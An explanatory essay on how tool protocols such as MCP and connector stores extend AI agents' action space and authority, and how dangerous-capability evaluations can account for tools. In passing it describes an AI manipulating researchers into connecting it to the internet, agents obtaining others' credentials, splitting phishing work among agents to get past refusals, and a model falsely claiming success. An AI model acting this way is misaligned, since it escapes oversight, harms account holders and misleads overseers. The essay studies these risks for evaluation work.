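# How tool protocols and connector marketplaces extend what AI agents can do, and how dangerous-capability evaluations can account for them

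## How an AI agent acts through tools

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again. The model outputs only text. That text can contain good instructions, as OpenAI pointed out in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), but something else has to carry them out. If a chatbot has no tools, the user does this. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests steps and the person opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. The model sees none of this, so it has to infer the current state and sometimes gets it wrong.

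Tools let a model take actions that a person would otherwise have to carry out for it. A tool is a program, usually written by a third party, that the model calls by name with a few arguments. An agent's tools determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. The accounts and permissions behind those tools determine its authority, including whose money it can spend and whose name goes on the emails it sends. The software around the model, known as a scaffold, runs the model in a loop and passes its calls to the tools. Scaffolds often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024.

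### A meeting request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a half-hour slot to meet a colleague next week and email an invitation. The user has already connected a work calendar and a mailbox by signing in and clicking "Allow".

The application asks each MCP server (a program that offers tools) what it has. The request bears the name `tools/list`, and the reply is a set of definitions. One of the calendar server's might look like this:

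```json
{
  "name": "find_free_slot",
  "description": "Find times when everyone named is free",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "people": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
      "minutes": { "type": "integer" },
      "week_of": { "type": "string", "description": "Date of the Monday" }
    },
    "required": ["people", "minutes"]
  }
}
```

The input schema formally defines the tool's arguments, their types, and which ones are required. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture overview (2026), the application combines the tool definitions from all its servers into a single registry for the model. The model can use a tool based on its name, description and schema, without seeing the code behind it.

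It then emits a tool call. In the protocol's format, minus a few bookkeeping fields, the call is short:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_slot",
    "arguments": {
      "people": ["ana@example.org"],
      "minutes": 30,
      "week_of": "2026-12-14"
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool name and arguments, and the application wrapped them in a call, which it now sends to the calendar server. The server runs ordinary software that checks the arguments, looks up both calendars under the user's credentials and returns the free times, say Tuesday at ten and Thursday at half past three. The application adds that answer to the conversation. The model chooses Tuesday, writes two polite sentences and makes a second call, to an email tool, with an address, a subject and a body. The colleague receives a normal message from the user's account.

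The application sends proof of the user's permission over its connection to the server, separately from the text the model writes, so a model can send mail from an account whose password it has never seen. The model can also recover from a mistaken call. If it asks for a week in the past, for example, the server can return an error in plain words. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, advises applications to show the model such errors so that it can adjust the arguments and try again.

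Whether anybody sees the invitation before it goes out depends on the application. The same chapter states that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the protocol does not prescribe how to involve the user. The Model Context Protocol's guide to servers lists options that include a dialog for each call and a setting that approves certain safe operations in advance.

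### What the protocol standardises

In MCP, the host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server, the host creates an internal component called a client, whose only function is to maintain the connection to that server. A server can run on the user's machine, as one that reads local files does, or on the systems of the company whose service it provides access to. For example, Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, runs its server on its own platform.

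Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are data to read (a file, a month of calendar entries), and prompts, which are reusable templates for a request. According to the guide to servers, the model decides when to call a tool, the application decides which resources to load, and the user picks a prompt. The guide's example is planning a holiday in Barcelona with three servers, one for travel, one for weather, and one for calendar and email. The user picks the travel server's "Plan a vacation" prompt. The model then searches for flights and hotels, checks the forecast through the weather server, makes the bookings, adds the trip to the calendar and sends a confirmation. No one had to write a program connecting the booking service to the calendar, because the model called each in turn.

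Applications discover tools while the system runs. A server's list of tools can change from one day to the next, and a server that supports notifications can alert subscribed clients to the change. The application then fetches the new list and updates the tools available to the model, even in the middle of a conversation. The list can also depend on the caller's authorization, so two people connected to the same server may have different tools. So nobody can determine an agent's action space from the model or the application alone, because it also depends on who is signed in to which servers and on when the list is checked.

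The first design principle in the Model Context Protocol's account of its architecture (2026) is that servers should be easy to build, so the host handles the complicated orchestration. A handful of large companies build hosts, whereas almost anyone with a service to offer could build a server. This division of labour probably accounts for a good deal of the protocol's spread.

The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how clients and servers exchange messages more than it changed the basic idea. Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client calling a remote server opened with a handshake, and the server could assign it a session number. The client's later requests then had to reach the same running copy of the server or one that shared its memory. The Model Context Protocol's release-candidate post (2026) gives an example of a search that took two requests under the old version and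 takes one under the new. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket or an open browser page, gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and use it across tools. When a server needs confirmation partway through a call, it returns a question, and the application repeats the original call with the answer attached.

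The Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026) also covers stricter handling of credentials, hints on how long an application may reuse a list of tools, and an official extension for long-running work, in which the server returns a receipt and the client checks on progress later. Calls over the web must now state the method and the tool's name in a header. This small change may matter more for oversight than the rest, because it lets a gateway, a relay between many agents and many servers, route or refuse a call without opening the message. Developers had been asking for servers that are cheaper to run for large numbers of users, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), and the changes provide this without giving agents any new actions.

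### Who writes the code: from plugins to connector stores

The pattern is older than MCP. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT with a dozen outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Each company supplied a new or existing API (an interface through which other programs can use a service), a machine-readable description of it and a short manifest file. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and ChatGPT gave the model their descriptions. Plugins already had nearly everything in the calendar example. The format was OpenAI's own, but the company wrote at the time that it expected open standards to emerge.

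Three months later, on 13 June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) let any developer building on its models describe functions to them. The model returns structured text naming the function to run, and the developer's own code runs it and passes the result back (Willison, 2023). This made agents much easier to build, but it shifted the work of connecting to services to the application developers, who each had to write or find the code for each service. Connecting ten applications to a hundred services could take a thousand separate pieces of connecting code.

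Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) addressed this duplication. If both sides follow one protocol, ten applications need ten clients and a hundred services need a hundred servers, for a total of 110 pieces of software instead of a thousand. Anthropic released the standard with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. It also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its model at the time, was good at writing new servers quickly, so the author of a tool may be a model.

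Anthropic's competitors adopted the protocol within six months. On 26 March 2025, OpenAI announced support in its toolkit for building agents and promised the same for ChatGPT's desktop application (statement preserved in Willison, 2025). Google followed in April (Tech Newsday, *Google Adopts Anthropic's Model Context Protocol*, 10 April 2025), and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" (Neowin, *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*). On 19 May, Microsoft (2025) announced broad support, which according to SiliconANGLE (2025) included Windows, GitHub, Azure and the business software Dynamics 365. Microsoft and GitHub joined the protocol's steering committee at the same time.

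On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and other shared software. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The protocol's existing maintainers stayed in charge of it.

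By then, the owners of large services had begun to write and run the servers themselves. The day after the donation, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025) introduced servers that Google operates on top of its existing APIs. Developers who wanted an agent to use Google's services had often had to find, install and maintain a volunteer's server, but now they can point their application at the address of a server Google runs.

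AI companies then opened marketplaces for these tools. In October 2025, OpenAI presented a kit for building apps inside ChatGPT, also based on MCP. Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow were among the first partners. OpenAI opened submissions and added a directory on 17 December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI reviews each app before listing it, and VentureBeat reports that the conditions include a privacy policy, suitability for teenagers and compliance with OpenAI's usage rules. Anthropic has a similar directory of connectors, which are ready-made links between Claude and outside services. The directory had more than 950 servers by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In a company that uses the newer sign-in arrangements, an administrator authorizes a connector once and staff find it already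 connected when they first log in.

A store of this kind filters what it lists, though not necessarily well. The protocol itself has no such filter. Developers can look up public servers in its official registry, but they can also connect a host to a server that appears in no list. A single connection to a gateway can give an agent access to a whole catalogue of tools. In the July 2026 release announcement, a Microsoft vice-president credits MCP with taking the company's agent platform, Foundry, from dozens of integrations to thousands, which agents reach through a single endpoint that also centralises identity and oversight. When a catalogue is too long for the model to read in full, the application can let it search for the tools it needs.

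The user of a connector signs in and gives permission. The model then has to choose the right tool, supply sensible values for its arguments and interpret the result, which seems less demanding than writing and debugging the program behind the tool. A programmer at the calendar company or the airline already did that work, perhaps years earlier, and any agent that can follow a description can now use it. Some agents do write code that calls tools in bulk, but a connector does not require it.

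### Narrow tools and general ones

A tool that sends one payment takes a recipient, an amount and perhaps a reference. Its author has fixed what it does, and the model can choose only those values. A shell, the text window through which programmers give a computer commands, may have an even shorter definition, with a single argument that can hold any command. With it, the agent can do whatever it can express as a command or a program, within the limits of the machine's permissions and network connection.

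A browser is also a general tool. It lets an agent do most of what a person can do on a website, and using it relies more on reading pages and clicking than on programming. Many tools fall somewhere between general and narrow. One example in the specification runs any query the model writes against a database, but it can't do anything outside that database.

A narrow tool can affect the outside world more than a general one, depending on what each is connected to. A payment tool does only one thing, but it can move real money if it is connected to a funded account, while a shell in an isolated sandbox can run any program without affecting anything outside. When OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, it also released two general tools of its own and restricted both. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter, which ran Python programs that the model wrote, had no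 internet access. The approved way for the model to act on outside services was through narrow third-party plugins.

Generality and authority are therefore separate, and an agent can have much of one and little of the other. MCP uses the same format for both kinds of tool. A host that connects to a shell, a mailbox and a bank receives three similar sets of definitions, even though they permit very different actions.

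### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomy, meaning an agent's ability to keep itself running, gather resources or carry on AI research without people directing it. Testers cannot let a model carry out a real attack, so they build substitutes, such as a practice network with known weaknesses or a laboratory problem that requires the same knowledge as a dangerous one but omits the dangerous details. They run the model on many of these and compare its scores with those of human experts or earlier models.

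Developers use the scores as evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A threshold is a level of ability that a developer describes in advance, along with what it will do if a model reaches that level, such as guarding the model's weights more closely, monitoring its use, restricting its release or withholding it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks of this kind. Often the developer wants to show that a model is below the threshold, because it can then release the model under existing safeguards.

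However, a low score is weak evidence of inability if the testers ran the test badly. The model may lack the skill, or it may have had a clumsy prompt, too few attempts, or no tool for the step where it got stuck. Elicitation means ruling out this second explanation through better prompts and scaffolds, suitable tools, and sometimes additional training. (MCP's documents also use "elicitation" for a server's question to the user, which is unrelated.) Tools are harder to account for than prompts because many testers do their work before release, with tools they have chosen, and a deployed agent may gain access to a new tool the following week.

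Concern about tools in particular goes back to OpenAI's plugins. Before launching them, OpenAI had people inside and outside the company red-team them, which means searching in an open-ended way for things that can go wrong. The testers found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information that users had entrusted to them. OpenAI did not report success rates or tie the findings to a threshold, so they show that these harms were possible but not how capable the model was of causing them.

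To assess cyber and autonomy risk, evaluators have relied heavily on tests of coding skill, the model's ability to write and debug working programs and shell commands. They do so largely because the feared activity consists of code. An attacker reads software for flaws, writes a program that exploits one and types commands on the compromised machine. An agent that wanted to copy itself elsewhere would have to set up a server, install software and keep it running, almost entirely through a shell. Evaluators also favor coding tasks because they can run them in a sealed container, repeat them cheaply and often grade them automatically by checking whether the program passes its tests.

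An agent that has only a shell can do what it can script, so its coding skill nearly determines its action space. OpenAI described a similar idea in 2023, when it wrote that it wanted models to use their programming skills as a natural interface to a computer's basic capabilities. A connector expands what the agent can do without improving its coding skill, because it supplies code that somebody else has written and, very often, access to a live account, which no sealed container has. An agent can pay an invoice through a payment connector without writing any payment software, so its score on a coding test is a poor indicator of whether it could make the payment.

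## What a tool adds that a model's own skill does not

A payment connector gives an agent stored skill, meaning a finished program that somebody else wrote. It also replaces a dozen smaller operations with one call. Each of those operations would take time and could go wrong, so the agent becomes more reliable and cheaper to run. Finally, the connector gives the agent authority, in this case the user's permission to spend from a funded account.

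A model with enough coding skill can replace the skill stored in a tool by writing the program itself. It can also replace much of the tool's reliability, because it makes fewer mistakes and can script the dozen operations to run in one go. But coding skill can't replace the access a tool provides, such as access to a bank account.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or by running code with API tokens, which are passwords for programs. Only the code route requires the model to know how to program, but the user has to grant access first on all three.

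### A five-step example

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a task has five steps and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If tools do three of the steps with 95% reliability and the model does the other two, the probability rises to 0.95³ × 0.6², or about 31%. A better model that already gets each step right 95% of the time finishes with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the same tools don't change that.

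If one step needs an account that the agent lacks, the agent has no chance of completing that step or the whole task, however good the model is. If a connector supplies the account and the step then succeeds 95% of the time, the weaker model's chance of completing the task rises from zero to 12%, and the stronger model's from zero to 77%.

| Situation | Model at 60% a step | Model at 95% a step |
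|---|---|---|
| No tools, every step possible | 8% | 77% |
| Tools do three steps at 95% | 31% | 77% |
| One step needs an account the agent lacks | 0% | 0% |
| A connector supplies the account and does that step at 95% | 12% | 77% |

Stored skill therefore helps weaker models more, while authority helps stronger ones more. The tools that took over three steps nearly quadrupled the weaker model's success but did not improve the stronger model's. The account helped the stronger model far more, because that model could already do everything else. An evaluator who knows that a model codes well can guess that ready-made programs will add little, but should expect a live account to add a lot.

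Multiplying the steps' success rates like this relies on two assumptions that don't hold for real agents. The first is that the steps are independent, so the chance of success at step four is the same whatever happened at steps one to three. The second is that a failed step ends the task.

Agents retry failed steps. If the weaker model notices each failure and gets one more attempt with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 84%. It then finishes 42% of the time without the tools and 70% with them, so the tools multiply its success rate by less than two, compared with almost four when it couldn't retry. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on simulated office work at Microsoft. On TheAgentCompany, one of its two benchmarks, agents that had only a shell made about 13 calls in a typical task, and 92% of the calls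 succeeded. At that rate, all 13 calls would succeed about a third of the time, yet the agents fully solved about half the tasks. The comparison is rough because tasks vary in length, but the agents were clearly completing tasks despite errors. After a failed shell call, the next call began with the same command about three-quarters of the time.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing at the software company ServiceNow, where successful and failed tasks contained errors at similar rates. One agent ordering an iPad garbled its request, then sent it to addresses that did not exist. But it then saved the request to a file, tried other addresses and placed the order.

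A retry helps only if the agent can see the error and the error has done no damage. An agent that has paid the wrong person, deleted a record or sent an email does not get a fresh attempt. The plain product is probably a better guide for such actions, which include many that dangerous-capability evaluations cover.

Steps can also fail together. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time may understand 60% of tasks from the start and complete all five steps of those, while failing every step of the rest. It would then finish 60% of tasks rather than 8%, and reliable tools for three of the steps would not raise that figure.

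A step's success rate also varies from one agent to the next. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models the same actions in two forms, as MCP tools and as typed commands, with identical software behind both. On simulated household tasks, the small open model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the MCP tools and 56.7 with the commands. On simulated shopping, it did better with the MCP tools, scoring 64.4 against 59.5 with the commands. The MCP and command runs diverged in 94.3% of 2,004 paired episodes, and early differences carried through later steps. The models were mostly small, so the format may matter less for stronger ones. Even so, the "95%" in the example would have to be specific to a particular model using the tool at a particular point in its work.

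### Affordances, action space and authority

Several authors have proposed terms for the difference between what a model can do and what its surroundings let it do. The most precise come from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. Their central notion is the affordance, which is any resource or opportunity in a system's environment that lets it affect the world, such as an internet connection. They then define three sets of capabilities:

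- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

A chatbot saved in cold storage, for example, has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual or reachable capability, because nobody has loaded it. A model that cannot add six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator online, so Sharkey and colleagues count six-digit addition as one of its reachable capabilities but not as a contextual one.

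On this account, a new connector adds an affordance, which leaves the absolute capabilities unchanged and enlarges the other two sets. The zero in the five-step example describes a contextual capability, and it may not last. An agent without an account could open one, find a password in a file, or persuade somebody to lend it access. A short list of affordances therefore guarantees less when the system is more capable. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that is connected to the outside only by a terminal for talking to researchers, and that manipulates them into connecting it to the internet.

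The definition of absolute capability is hard to apply to tools, however. Under some hypothetical set of affordances, any model that can follow a description could pay an invoice, launch an advertising campaign or unlock a door. Nearly every action that a tool can perform therefore counts as an absolute capability, and no test could cover them all. The boundary between capabilities and affordances is also unclear. Sharkey and colleagues treat the prompt as part of the system and point out that putting documentation for hacking software in a prompt can give a system new abilities. A tool's description is also prompt text, so a connector can change the system itself as well as its surroundings. Sharkey and colleagues' practical advice still applies, because they want auditors to examine any proposed change in affordances, explicitly including plugins.

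Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates it by contrasting the claim that a batter can hit a home run with the claim that the batter can hit one on the next pitch. Capability thresholds usually refer to general abilities, while test results come from particular attempts under particular conditions.

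Stein's taxonomy instead separates autonomy, goal complexity and action space. Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without direction, and it depends on configuration. The same coding agent may ask permission at every step or work through a long job from one prompt. Goal complexity, the ability to break down a large objective and keep at it, depends on the underlying model and its memory. Only the action space depends on tools. This distinction is useful because it shows that connecting more services does not in itself make an agent more autonomous. But the taxonomy counts logins and digital wallets as action tools, which makes authority part of the action space. This can hide a large difference in authority between two agents, because one signed in as an intern may have the same email tool and list of actions as one signed in as the finance director.

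In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate a model's authority from its skill. Even a simple mouse click can confirm an irreversible deletion. In their framework, people attach tools, sessions and permissions to a model at the deployment stage, which changes the model's risk profile. They offer the framework as a way to organise the literature and do not test it as a causal theory. It still describes connectors well, because users attach tools and permissions to a model when they sign in and click "Allow".

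### Assessing the model or the system

If so much depends on what people attach to a model, should testers assess models at all? In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, questions about safety make sense only for a particular context of use. Their main example is phishing. The malicious part is the web page or attachment that the email leads to, which the model writing the email has no access to. The email itself is ordinary, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

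They make a similar point about biological weapons, arguing that the relevant information is already public and that the hard part is obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They criticise an OpenAI study for testing whether a model helped people find information, when a would-be attacker first needs a laboratory and reagents. The study did not measure help with getting access to these, which knowledge alone does not provide.

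Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mostly to misuse and allow exceptions for content such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. The phishing example also fits a chatbot better than a connected agent. An agent that builds the fake page, writes the email and sends it can see the whole scheme and could refuse. An attacker can get around this by dividing the work among several agents, each of which sees only an innocent-looking piece.

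*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for their view. It ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. The rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), so a model that looks safe in one test environment may look unsafe in another. However, the benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk and largely measure how a model behaves when it meets a harmful request or a trap. Rankings by capability might still be stable.

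The argument for attaching thresholds to the model is that a developer has to decide whether to release it before anyone knows which tools its users will connect. At that point, the model is the part of the eventual agent that the developer certainly controls. Sharkey and colleagues note that users can add new scaffolding after deployment, and someone intent on misuse can be expected to bring whatever programs, accounts and money the job requires. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them when somebody releases a dangerous connector.

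This seems right about who must decide and when. It is less helpful for deciding what to test, because a model without tools only produces text. The disagreement can be stated in terms of P(m, t, a), the probability that model m completes some harmful task with tools t and authority a. Assessing a product means estimating P for the product's actual tools and permissions. Assessing a model before release means finding the largest value of P across the combinations of t and a that a plausible misuser could assemble. For the purposes of a threshold, that maximum is a property of the model, but it depends on the available tools as well as the weights. It can rise when someone publishes a new connector, so a finding that a model is below a threshold can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

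The maximum is the right quantity for deliberate misuse but a poor guide to accidents, because people who connect a work mailbox are not searching for the most dangerous combination available. The permissions they actually grant are more informative. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket rules favoring either approach do not help.

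On the design of tests, the two camps are closer than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that red teaming can certify a model as safe from misuse, but they want red teams to build better attack pipelines, so that defenders get early warning of what the latest models make possible. That amounts to testing a model with the strongest tools an attacker might have, which is also what the search for a maximum requires. (How evaluators might choose those tools is a practical question of its own.)

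### Can a model with a shell build its own connectors?

Anyone who favours testing models could reply that the search for tools is unnecessary, because a model that can program will build any connector it needs if it has a shell. A test with a shell would then already include everything that a marketplace could add.

For strong coding models, the evidence supports a good part of this. Mak and colleagues compared agents that had a catalogue of specialised tools with agents that had only a shell. The shell-only agents scored higher on both benchmarks, by more than 20 percentage points on TheAgentCompany, and adding the catalogue changed their scores by less than one point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The shell-only agents were also usually cheaper to run, because one shell call can combine several commands, so a ready-made tool that saves money with a weak model may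 end up costing more with a strong one. In another condition, agents encouraged to save programs for reuse wrote their own clients for the test's file-sharing, chat and project-management services, in effect rebuilding the connectors. Newer models have since overtaken both models in the study and presumably need the catalogue even less.

Bechard and colleagues found an even larger gap between shell agents and agents using off-the-shelf MCP servers, and traced most of it to the narrowness of the tools. One agent, for example, failed to order an iPad because its catalogue had no ordering tool. The gap nearly closed when they replaced the catalogue with a single generic tool that could send any request to the platform's API. These results suggest that a long list of connectors does not necessarily give an agent a large action space, though they would differ for a model that was worse at programming.

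Even a shell gives a model access to programs that other people have written over decades, so a test with a shell measures more than the model's own skill. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes the usual command-line set-up as a shell, a few file operations and a line in the prompt noting that programs such as `git` and `gh` are installed. `gh` is GitHub's own command-line client, which is effectively a connector.

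Some functions are also hard to use from a program. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but Bechard and colleagues' shell agents never managed to do this. One found what looked like the right address and received a success response, but nothing changed because the feature depends on browser session cookies. An agent with a browser did it in two clicks. The platform's visual editor for automated workflows likewise had no equivalent public API.

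A model can write a missing program only if it knows what the program should do, and in specialised work it often does not. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can consult. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the three combinations where agents were told to write their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some never found the files they had written, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports that self-written skills rarely improved accuracy on investment tasks, and *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit from model-written skills in data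 science.

The shell agents at ServiceNow are a partial exception. They wrote notes while working through hundreds of tasks, and their success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.3 points, depending on the platform. Most of the notes were about pitfalls and field names they had discovered by trial and error. A model can apparently replace stored expertise when it has somewhere to practise and feedback on its results. An agent attempting something dangerous for the first time may have neither, so a specialist's tool could still help it even if it codes well.

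The last thing a tool can add is authority, meaning permission to use a service. Agents in the Microsoft and ServiceNow studies didn't have to get access themselves. The Microsoft team's benchmark ran its own copies of the services, and ServiceNow's researchers supplied API access to theirs. An agent could write a flawless client for a bank's API and still have no account to use it on. A model with programming skill may get around this by finding and exploiting a flaw to obtain someone else's credentials, and a cyber evaluation with a shell and a practice network tests for that. But such an evaluation would miss an agent that misuses an account its owner has already connected, because the agent doesn't need to break in.

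## Experiments that give the same model more tools

The simplest way to measure what tools add is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them. Researchers have done this mostly on harmless work, such as editing spreadsheets or planning a chemical synthesis. The tools in these experiments have expertise built in and reduce the number of steps the agent must take. They seldom give the agent new permissions, because it already has full access to the test machine.

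### Desktop work with and without MCP tools

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent looks at screenshots of a real desktop and operates its programs with mouse and keyboard. It omits eight tasks that needed Google Drive, leaving 361, and adds 158 MCP tools for seven common applications. Installing an extension in the editor VS Code, for example, takes at least four steps with mouse and keyboard and one with a tool. The agent could choose a tool or a mouse action at every step. Jia and colleagues ran each model three times in each condition, with a limit of 15 steps in one set of runs and 50 in another. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

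| Model | 15 steps, mouse and keyboard | 15 steps, tools added | 50 steps, mouse and keyboard | 50 steps, tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4 | 31.3 | 33.8 | 39.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 43.3 |

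The two models with the lowest scores gained most. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 could reason well for their time but were bad at using a mouse, and tools let them skip the menus where they got lost. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 250 tasks for which reviewers had judged that a tool would save effort. At 15 steps, Gemini went from 6.3% to 24.9% on those tasks and from 9.8% to 9.9% on the rest. Claude 4 Sonnet could already complete many of the same tasks by clicking, so a tool often only reduced the number of steps it needed. At the 50-step limit, its average run fell from 24.7 steps to 20.1. The five-step example earlier showed the same pattern, with ready-made steps helping the weaker model but not the stronger one.

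A low starting score did not guarantee a large gain from tools, though. Qwen2.5-VL began at about the same level as o3 but gained less than one point from tools at 50 steps, and its runs became longer. It was apparently bad at both clicking and calling tools. Even with 50 steps and all its tools, o3 completed far fewer tasks than Claude 4 Sonnet did with only a mouse and keyboard.

The measured benefit of tools also depends on the step limit. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 5.1 points from tools with a limit of 15 steps and 3.2 points with a limit of 50, presumably because an agent with more steps has time to complete tasks the slower way, without tools.

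### Tools made from a model's own solutions

The main weakness of the experiment is that some of the tools began as solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. Jia and colleagues asked o3 to write code for every task in OSWorld, kept the 72 programs that solved their tasks, and had o3 package these as tools. They added 192 tools from existing MCP servers. At least two reviewers examined each of the 264 candidates and removed duplicates and tools useful for only one task, which left 158. This review removed the worst cases, but the remaining tools made from task solutions probably still suit the benchmark better than tools from a public directory would, and some of the gains may reflect this.

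The same fact is evidence that a tool can store one model's coding skill for others to use. Given a mouse, a keyboard and 50 steps, o3 completed about 46 of the 361 tasks, but it wrote working programs for 72, though the two figures come from different numbers of attempts. Once those programs were tools, a model could call them even if it could not have written them. It is unclear how much of Gemini's gain came from o3's code, because Jia and colleagues did not test the 72 tools separately from the others.

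In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues later tested this kind of transfer directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 build tools for quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics, with automatic tests and a second agent to review each tool. Weaker coding agents then used the finished tools, and their success rates rose by up to 16.5 percentage points. These agents could all write programs themselves, so the tools mainly gave them well-tested code with the right scientific method built in. The experiment included only 24 tasks, and the typical gain was smaller. Models have a poor record of writing skills for their own use, and this result probably differs because a stronger model wrote and tested the tools.

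### Too many tools at once

In the main experiment, the software showed the model only the tools for the application it was using. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its score at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. They attributed the drop to the length of the tool descriptions, which seemed to make the model less likely to use tools at all. On the 250 tasks where tools could help, the share the model completed using a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%.

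Some of a five-point change could be chance. Just shuffling the alphabetical list of tools raised Gemini's score by 2.2 points, and all of that rise came from tasks in which no tool was supposed to save effort. But the drop with the long list was larger, and it occurred where one would expect it. Even so, Gemini scored twice as high with the long list as with no tools.

An evaluator who connects a model to every available server without letting it search the catalogue may underestimate what the model can do. Search doesn't solve the harder problem of combining tools. On tasks that required four tool calls, Claude 4 Sonnet completed none with mouse and keyboard and 16.7% with the tools.

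### Why later tests on the same tasks disagree

*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that tools made strong models worse on the same benchmark. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 61.9% to 48.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 47.7% to 43.5%. Jia and colleagues, however, had found that tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 40.1% to 43.3%. The two teams' scores with tools are almost identical, so the difference is mainly in the scores without them.

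The scaffold probably explains much of this. For the Claude models, Hu and colleagues compared their own runs with tools to runs without tools that OSWorld had already published. Jia and colleagues put every model in one scaffold and acknowledged that some models might do better in another. The drop for Claude 4.5 Sonnet may therefore come from the change of scaffold, and the gain for Claude 4 Sonnet from a weak starting point.

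Hu and colleagues ran both conditions themselves for two Qwen3-VL models, which scored 0.8 and 3.0 points lower with tools than without. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, almost never called a tool. Hu and colleagues then trained it on examples that mixed tool calls with mouse actions, and rewarded it for using tools where they helped. The trained version scored 42.9% without tools and 46.8% with them. So a model that gains nothing from tools at first may gain after training, and an evaluation that skips the training could miss this.

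*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest of these comparisons. It kept the scaffold and tools the same and ran 309 of the tasks five times, using two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. With tools, the version that reasons in writing before it acts improved from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the version that doesn't fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. The second version more often claimed success when it had failed, and it sometimes called tools that did not exist. Fan and colleagues note that the two versions differ in more than their reasoning, so reasoning may not be the cause.

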